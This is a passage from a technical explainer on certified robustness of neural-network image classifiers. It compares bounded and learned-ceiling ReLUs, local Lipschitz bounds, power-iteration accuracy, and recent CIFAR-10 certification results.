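The enclosed area is a rough measure of the precision lost. The area is t(|l| + u − t)/2 with the ceiling and |l|u/2 without it, so the ceiling reduces the area only if |l| is greater than t. With u = 3 and t = 1, the ceiling reduces the area from 4.5 to 2.5 if l is −3, but increases it from 0.75 to 1.25 if l is −0.5.

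The linear method does even worse on the interval from 0.4 to 3.0. An ordinary ReLU is a straight line there, so the method encloses it exactly. The ceiling adds a kink at 1, which gives the enclosure an area of 0.6. On this interval, the ceiling therefore helps the other method but not the linear one.

An exact method has to treat each straight piece of the activation as a separate case. Mixed-integer programs do this with variables that can only be 0 or 1. For a bounded ReLU whose interval crosses both kinks, let a be 1 if the input x is above 0, and let b be 1 if it is above t. The output y then has to satisfy

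0 ≤ y ≤ ta

y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

y ≥ tb

y ≥ x − (u − t)b

Setting both variables to 0 forces y = 0, setting only a to 1 forces y = x, and setting both to 1 forces y = t. Setting only b to 1 is impossible, because y would have to be at most 0 and at least t. An ordinary ReLU needs only one such variable. Ten units that cross both kinks can therefore have up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of cases, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ordinary ReLUs. Solvers rule out many combinations early, but no known method of exact verification is fast on all networks, even those without a ceiling. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that the problem is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks.

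The table shows how many cases a verifier has to consider for one unit.

| Range of the unit's input | Ordinary ReLU | Bounded ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Constant | Constant |
| Crosses 0 only | 2 cases | 2 cases |
| Between 0 and t | Linear | Linear |
| Crosses t only | Linear | 2 cases |
| Crosses 0 and t | 2 cases | 3 cases |
| Above t | Linear | Constant |

A ceiling makes a proof easier when a unit stays above it for every permitted input, and usually harder when the unit's input can fall on either side. For a first-layer unit, this depends on whether the perturbation budget is smaller than the unit's saturation distance. Neither initialisation nor ordinary training is designed to place units favourably, so Huang and colleagues made this part of training.

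### Learned ceilings and deleted units

ReLUθ is a bounded ReLU with a separate learned ceiling θ for each unit. For each training image and perturbation budget ε, the program first finds an interval for every unit's input. It calculates the interval's limits by interval propagation and again from the network's global Lipschitz bound, then keeps the tighter limits. In the Lipschitz calculation, if the preceding layer's output vector can move by at most a distance ρ, the unit's input can move by at most ρ times the length of the unit's weight vector.

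The program deletes the rows and columns of every unit that these intervals show to be constant, then multiplies the spectral norms of the reduced matrices:

L(x) ≤ ‖W₃ reduced‖ × ‖W₂ reduced‖ × ‖W₁ reduced‖

for a network with three weight matrices. This product is never larger than the global bound.

Only constant units reduce the product. A linear relaxation is also exact for a unit whose input stays between 0 and the ceiling, but Huang and colleagues found no way to use this that guarantees a bound at least as tight as the global one. They tried merging the weight matrices on either side of such units. In a network with three matrices, this gives a sum of four terms, which can exceed the global bound even if the first term is small.

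The training loss then uses the local bound L(x). In its simplest form, the method adds √2 × ε × L(x) to the score of every wrong class and trains the network to choose the right class anyway. The factor is √2 because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times as much as the whole score vector. If the right class still has the highest score, the prediction is certified for the budget ε.

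Huang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that had a global bound of 7.89 and an average local bound of 6.68 after training. At their budget of ε = 36/255, or 0.141, these bounds add 1.58 and 1.33 to the wrong classes' scores. If the right class scores 4.0 and its closest rival 2.5, the rival could reach 4.08 under the global bound, so that bound doesn't certify the prediction. The local bound does, because it limits the rival to 3.83.

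They also proposed a sparsity loss that rewards units for becoming constant. For a unit with the interval [l, u], it is

max(0, u) + λ × max(0, θ − l)

The first term falls as the whole interval moves below zero, and the second falls as it moves above the ceiling, so no unit can bring both to zero. Huang and colleagues gave the ceiling term a tenth of the weight in their ReLU experiments on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they set the weight of the entire sparsity loss to zero, so those results don't depend on it.

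### The bound on a three-layer example

The three-layer example from the discussion of saturation shows the deletion's effect and its drawback. The network has W₁ = W₂ = diag(3, 2, 1) and W₃ = [1 1 1], a ceiling of 1 on every hidden unit, and the input (1, −1, 0). The input can change by at most 0.1 in ℓ2 norm, so each coordinate can move by at most 0.1.

1. The first matrix gives the three units inputs of 2.7 to 3.3, −2.2 to −1.8, and −0.1 to 0.1.
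2. Their outputs are exactly 1, exactly 0, and 0 to 0.1.
3. The second matrix turns these into inputs of exactly 3, exactly 0, and 0 to 0.1.
4. The outputs of the second hidden layer are again 1, 0, and 0 to 0.1.

Only the third unit varies in either layer. Deleting the others leaves each matrix with one nonzero weight, equal to 1, so the local bound is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The global bound is 3 × 3 × √3 = 9√3, or about 15.6.

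If the network's output is the margin, it equals 1 at this input. The global bound then gives a certified radius of 1/15.6 = 0.064, which is too small for the budget of 0.1, but the local bound is sufficient. Without the ceiling, the margin is 9 and even the global bound gives a radius of 9/15.6 = 0.58, so the ceiling is not needed to certify this input.

With the ceiling, the local proof works for a budget of up to 2/3, where the first unit's input can drop from 3 to 1 and leave saturation. Without the ceiling, the local bound is 9√2 and the proof works for a budget of up to 9/(9√2) = 0.71. The ceiling therefore doesn't enlarge the certificate here, and any benefit has to come from training.

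### Why the power iteration must converge

The proof also depends on computing the spectral norms correctly. For large matrices, programs usually estimate them by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescaling the result to length 1 each time. The vector gradually turns towards the direction the matrix stretches most, and the stretch in that direction is the spectral norm.

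Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz bound too small and the certified radius too large. For diag(3, 2, 1) and a starting vector with three equal entries, one iteration gives 2.65 and two give 2.93, while the true norm is 3. Using 2.65 for both of the first two matrices in the example would give a global bound of 12.1 instead of 15.6, making the claimed radius 29% too large. CLEVER's sampled gradients can cause a similar error, but with power iteration, running more iterations normally removes it.

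The local bound makes the problem harder because each image deletes a different set of units. A program that uses only the global bound can keep one vector per layer and improve it slightly after every training step. Huang and colleagues had to store a separate vector for each image at each layer, since the vector from one image may be a poor starting point for another. On a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, they compared this with starting from random vectors.

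| Power iteration during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 2 iterations | 76.7% | 69.0% | 0.5% |
| Random start, 5 iterations | 73.7% | 66.8% | 46.0% |
| Random start, 10 iterations | 72.0% | 65.8% | 51.6% |
| Stored vector, 2 iterations | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |

With two iterations from a random start, training minimised an estimate far below the true norm, so it barely constrained the network. The certificates disappeared when the evaluation calculated the norms more carefully. That network still has the highest accuracy under PGD in the table. Its certified accuracy of 0.5% means that this bound can certify only 0.5% of the images, not that attacks succeed on the rest.

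For evaluation, Huang and colleagues iterated until the vector changed by no more than 0.001 between iterations, which took 137 iterations on average for one layer. This test is sensible but doesn't prove convergence. For diag(3, 2, 1), an iteration starting from (0, 1, 1) would converge to 2 instead of the largest singular value, 3, though a random start makes such a case very unlikely. Two large singular values that are nearly equal can also slow the iteration so much that it seems to have stopped.

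Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above, such as Gram iteration, because stopping them early only makes the certificate smaller. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) went further and wrote a certifier for ordinary ReLU networks in Dafny, a language whose code can be automatically checked against a mathematical specification. Their certifier uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers and computes proven upper bounds after training.

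Tobler and colleagues also found mistakes in the published code of GloRo (Globally-Robust Neural Networks), a certified training method that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline. To exploit one of these, they trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This rescaling leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged and doesn't meaningfully change the correct Lipschitz constants. But the code calculated far smaller constants for the rescaled network and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images that the code had certified as robust. The cause was a bug in handling small weights, not early stopping. It shows that errors in the certification code can produce false certificates, but not that GloRo's published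 accuracies are wrong.

### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues added their local bound and learned ceilings to two existing training methods, GloRo and BCP. GloRo adds a "not certified" class to the network. The score of this class is the highest that any class other than the predicted one could reach under the global bound, so a prediction is certified only if its own score is higher. BCP (box constrained propagation) encloses the possible outputs of each layer in a box, computed by interval propagation, and a ball, computed from the global Lipschitz bound. It then trains against the worst scores that the last layer can produce from points lying in both.

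The ℓ2 budgets were 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST budget is large, slightly above the average change of 1.50 that the Carlini-Wagner attack used to fool Weng and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network. The PGD attack took 100 steps. In the table, "local" means that Huang and colleagues added both their bound and ceilings.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
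| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | GloRo | 92.9% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| MNIST | GloRo, local | 96.3% | 78.2% | 55.8% |
| MNIST | BCP | 92.4% | 65.8% | 47.9% |
| MNIST | BCP, local | 93.0% | 66.7% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 70.7% | 63.8% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo, local | 76.4% | 69.2% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
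| CIFAR-10 | BCP, local | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |

The local version did better than its baseline on all three measures in every pair. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by 3 points over BCP and 2 over GloRo, while clean accuracy rose by at least 5 points. The gain in clean accuracy may be more valuable, because certified training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images.

The 54.3% figure is the best of three training runs. The mean was 53.96% (standard deviation 0.60 points), still about 2.7 points above the reported BCP result.

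If the norms are right, the certifiably trained BCP network with local bounds is more robust at this budget than the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its robust accuracy is at least 54.3%. The ordinary network's is at most 32.5%, because PGD fooled it on all the other images that it had classified correctly. No stronger attack can reverse this ranking. The attack results for capped activations can't rule out a reversal in their own comparisons.

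True robust accuracy lies between 51.3% and 60.8% for BCP and between 54.3% and 64.8% for the local version. Because these ranges overlap, the comparison doesn't show that learned ceilings made BCP more robust. The certified gain might come from easier proofs instead. The local version's higher PGD accuracy suggests a real improvement but doesn't prove it.

Adversarial training can make a network resist attacks without making its robustness provable. On the same CIFAR-10 architecture, a network with standard adversarial training reached 70.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 64.8% for the local BCP network. The adversarially trained network's certified accuracy was zero, because its average local Lipschitz bound was 18,500. An ordinary network in the same experiment had an average local bound of 481 million. Under the simple rule, its score for the correct class would have to lead by about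 96 million to certify a prediction at this budget.

Other verifiers can sometimes prove more, but they take longer. Huang and colleagues trained a network by combining adversarial training with an older method that encourages each ReLU to stay on one side of zero, then checked it with a strong general-purpose verifier. On CIFAR-10, a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers reached 57.4% clean and 51.1% certified accuracy, and verification took about 150 hours of GPU time. With their own method, the same architecture reached 70.1% and 53.5%, and verifying the entire test set took seven minutes.

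The local bound also needs less computation at test time than its definition suggests. On the network with 54.3% certified accuracy, the global bound alone certifies 51.0% of the images, and another 35.2% are either misclassified or successfully attacked by PGD. Only the remaining 13.8% need the local bound, which certifies 3.3% of all images and leaves 10.5% undecided. But training takes 69.8 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 26.0 for BCP and 6.5 for GloRo.

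### What the learned ceilings contribute

The local versions differ from their baselines in at least two ways, because they train with a local bound and have learned ceilings. Huang and colleagues didn't train a network with the local bound and ordinary ReLUs, so their results don't show how much of the gain depends on having a ceiling. Several of their other measurements narrow the possibilities.

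Applying the local bound to a finished BCP network raised its certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%, so a local bound does little for a network that wasn't trained with it. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the ceiling. Ordinary ReLUs might also have adapted if trained with the local bound, because units held at zero have constant outputs without any ceiling.

The global bound certifies 51.0% of images for the local BCP network, close to ordinary BCP's 51.3%, so the extra certified images seem to come from the deletions made for individual images. These deletions could remove more than 45% of the rows and columns. Huang and colleagues report how many units stayed constant, but not how many of those were held at the ceiling rather than at zero. Counting these separately would be easy and would show how often the ceilings matter.

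Their test of the sparsity loss on Tiny-ImageNet is less encouraging. All the networks used learned ceilings and the local bound, and only the loss weight varied.

| Weight of the sparsity loss | Certified | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9% | 30.6% | 28.3% |
| 0.01 | 20.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% |
| 0.03 | 20.2% | 29.7% | 27.3% |
| 0.1 | 19.8% | 28.9% | 26.7% |

BCP without any of these additions reached 20.0% certified accuracy on the same architecture. Learned ceilings and a local bound therefore did not improve certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet unless the sparsity loss was added, and even then the gain was 0.7 points. Clean accuracy rose by about two points without the sparsity loss.

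The number of constant units is a poor guide to the tightness of the bound. The local BCP network had more varying units than the ordinary BCP network, but its average local bound was tighter, at 6.68 against 11.08. Huang and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to delete the rows and columns that contribute most to the bound and to leave the others free for classification. For example, deleting the second and third rows of the matrix diag(3, 2, 1) leaves its spectral norm at 3, while deleting only the first lowers it to 2.

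But selective deletion explains only part of that difference. The local network's global bound was also smaller, at 7.89 against 11.35, and the global bound is calculated without regard to which units are constant. On a multiplicative scale, about 70% of the gap between the two local bounds was present in the global ones. A smaller bound could also reflect smaller scores, which don't affect robustness. The certified accuracies account for this because they depend on the size of each bound relative to the margin.

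Ceilings can help only if the method looks at a limited region. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, developed a tighter global bound from the smallest and largest slopes of the activation. For a network with one hidden layer, weight matrices W and G, and slopes between 0 and 1, it is

½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖

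With W = diag(3, 1) and G = diag(1, 3), this gives 1.5 + 4.5 = 6, compared with 9 for the usual product of norms. Adding a ceiling leaves this bound at 6, because a bounded ReLU has the same smallest and largest slopes as an ordinary one. Fazlyab and colleagues also doubted that local versions of the norm product have any advantage over other local methods, which may be more accurate for a similar amount of computation. Huang and colleagues' method certified more images than several relaxation-based methods, which partly answers this doubt, but they didn't test whether those methods would also benefit from learned ceilings.

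The components' effects could be separated by training four networks for each dataset, one for each combination of activation (ordinary ReLU or ReLUθ) and bound (global or local). The sparsity loss could be left out, as it was on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If ordinary ReLUs with the local bound also reached 54%, the ceilings would be unnecessary.

### MaxMin and flat regions

The MaxMin activation helped more than the local bound did. It takes units in pairs and outputs the larger value first, so inputs of −3 and 5 become 5 and −3. This reorders the inputs without shrinking any difference to zero. On CIFAR-10, replacing ReLUs with MaxMin, which has no ceiling, raised GloRo's certified accuracy from 49.3% to 58.4%.

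Huang and colleagues clipped MaxMin to create constant regions, with a learned upper limit on the larger output and a learned lower limit on the smaller one. With limits of 2 and −1, the outputs 5 and −3 become 2 and −1. Clipped MaxMin with the BCP loss reached 77.4% clean and 60.7% certified accuracy. The best unclipped competitor in their comparison used weight matrices that preserve length and reached 75.3% and 59.2%. The methods also differ in their losses and bounds, so the 1.5-point gain in certified accuracy doesn't measure the effect of clipping.

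MaxMin's advantage suggests that ceilings are a disadvantage in networks that rely on a global Lipschitz bound. As with the steep ramp, saturation can shrink the margin without lowering the global Lipschitz constant, which reduces the certified radius even if the decision boundary hasn't moved.

A network that certifies with a global bound should therefore avoid flat regions between the image and the boundary. Huang and colleagues instead create flat regions and use a local bound to exploit them. Brau and colleagues note that GroupSort activations, which include MaxMin, preserve the length of the gradient, whereas a ReLU can shorten it. But flat regions aren't an absolute obstacle. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same limit on its slope. In these networks, the shortcut around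 each layer carries a signal even when the layer's ReLUs are off.

### Certified networks in 2025 and 2026

Recent networks with the highest certified accuracies mostly follow the global approach. Their layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction, so the bound for the whole network is also 1. One forward pass gives both the prediction and its certified radius, which is the margin divided by √2. At a budget of 36/255, the correct class needs a margin of only 0.20.

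Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) introduced a network of this type in *LipNeXt*. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. It replaces convolutions with an operation that shifts some of the features by one pixel in each direction, which also preserves length. The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the features and leaves the rest unchanged. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kink, so it has no ceiling or flat part.

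The table compares CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. BRONet, a 2025 network, also uses orthogonal layers. The extra data are synthetic images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Extra data | Parameters | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCP, local, clipped MaxMin (2021) | No | About 2 million | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| BRONet (2025) | No | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | No | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
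| BRONet (2025) | Yes | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | Yes | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |

The best of these results is 21 points above the clipped MaxMin network, with higher clean accuracy. LipNeXt's largest CIFAR-10 network also has more than 200 times as many parameters as the 2021 network (whose size is calculated from its layer dimensions) and was trained differently, so the gap cannot be attributed to the absence of ceilings. Adding synthetic images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt raised its certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% with the same activation.

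Hu and colleagues also tested several activations in that network, without the extra data. MaxMin gave a certified accuracy of 72.7%. Taking the absolute value of half, three quarters or all of the features gave 72.9%, 73.2% and 72.5%. All four activations preserve the length of the gradient, and the differences between their accuracies are tiny compared with the gains from scale and data. None has a ceiling, so the test doesn't measure how much a flat region would reduce certified accuracy.

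ReLUs remain competitive in some designs. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, SLL, a residual network whose layers combine ordinary ReLUs with a shortcut, reached 64.8% certified accuracy without extra data. None of the constructions that Brau and colleagues list uses a capped activation. A learned ceiling might still help a network of this type if it were evaluated with a local bound, but the gain from deletions would have to exceed the loss in margin.

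These results depend on numerical precision too. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and approximates the update that keeps its matrices orthogonal, correcting the accumulated error after each pass through the data. Brau and colleagues warn that the claimed Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic used throughout the process, not just in the final certification step.

Randomised smoothing provides a different kind of certificate for networks with any activation, including a bounded ReLU. It classifies many copies of an image, each with added Gaussian noise, and returns the class that wins the vote. The size of the majority determines a certified radius. The noise resembles the Gaussian augmentation that Zantedeschi and colleagues used, but smoothing also adds it at every prediction. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and according to Hu and colleagues it takes thousands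 to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image. It covers the vote over noisy copies, so it wouldn't apply to the same bounded-ReLU network classifying a single clean image.
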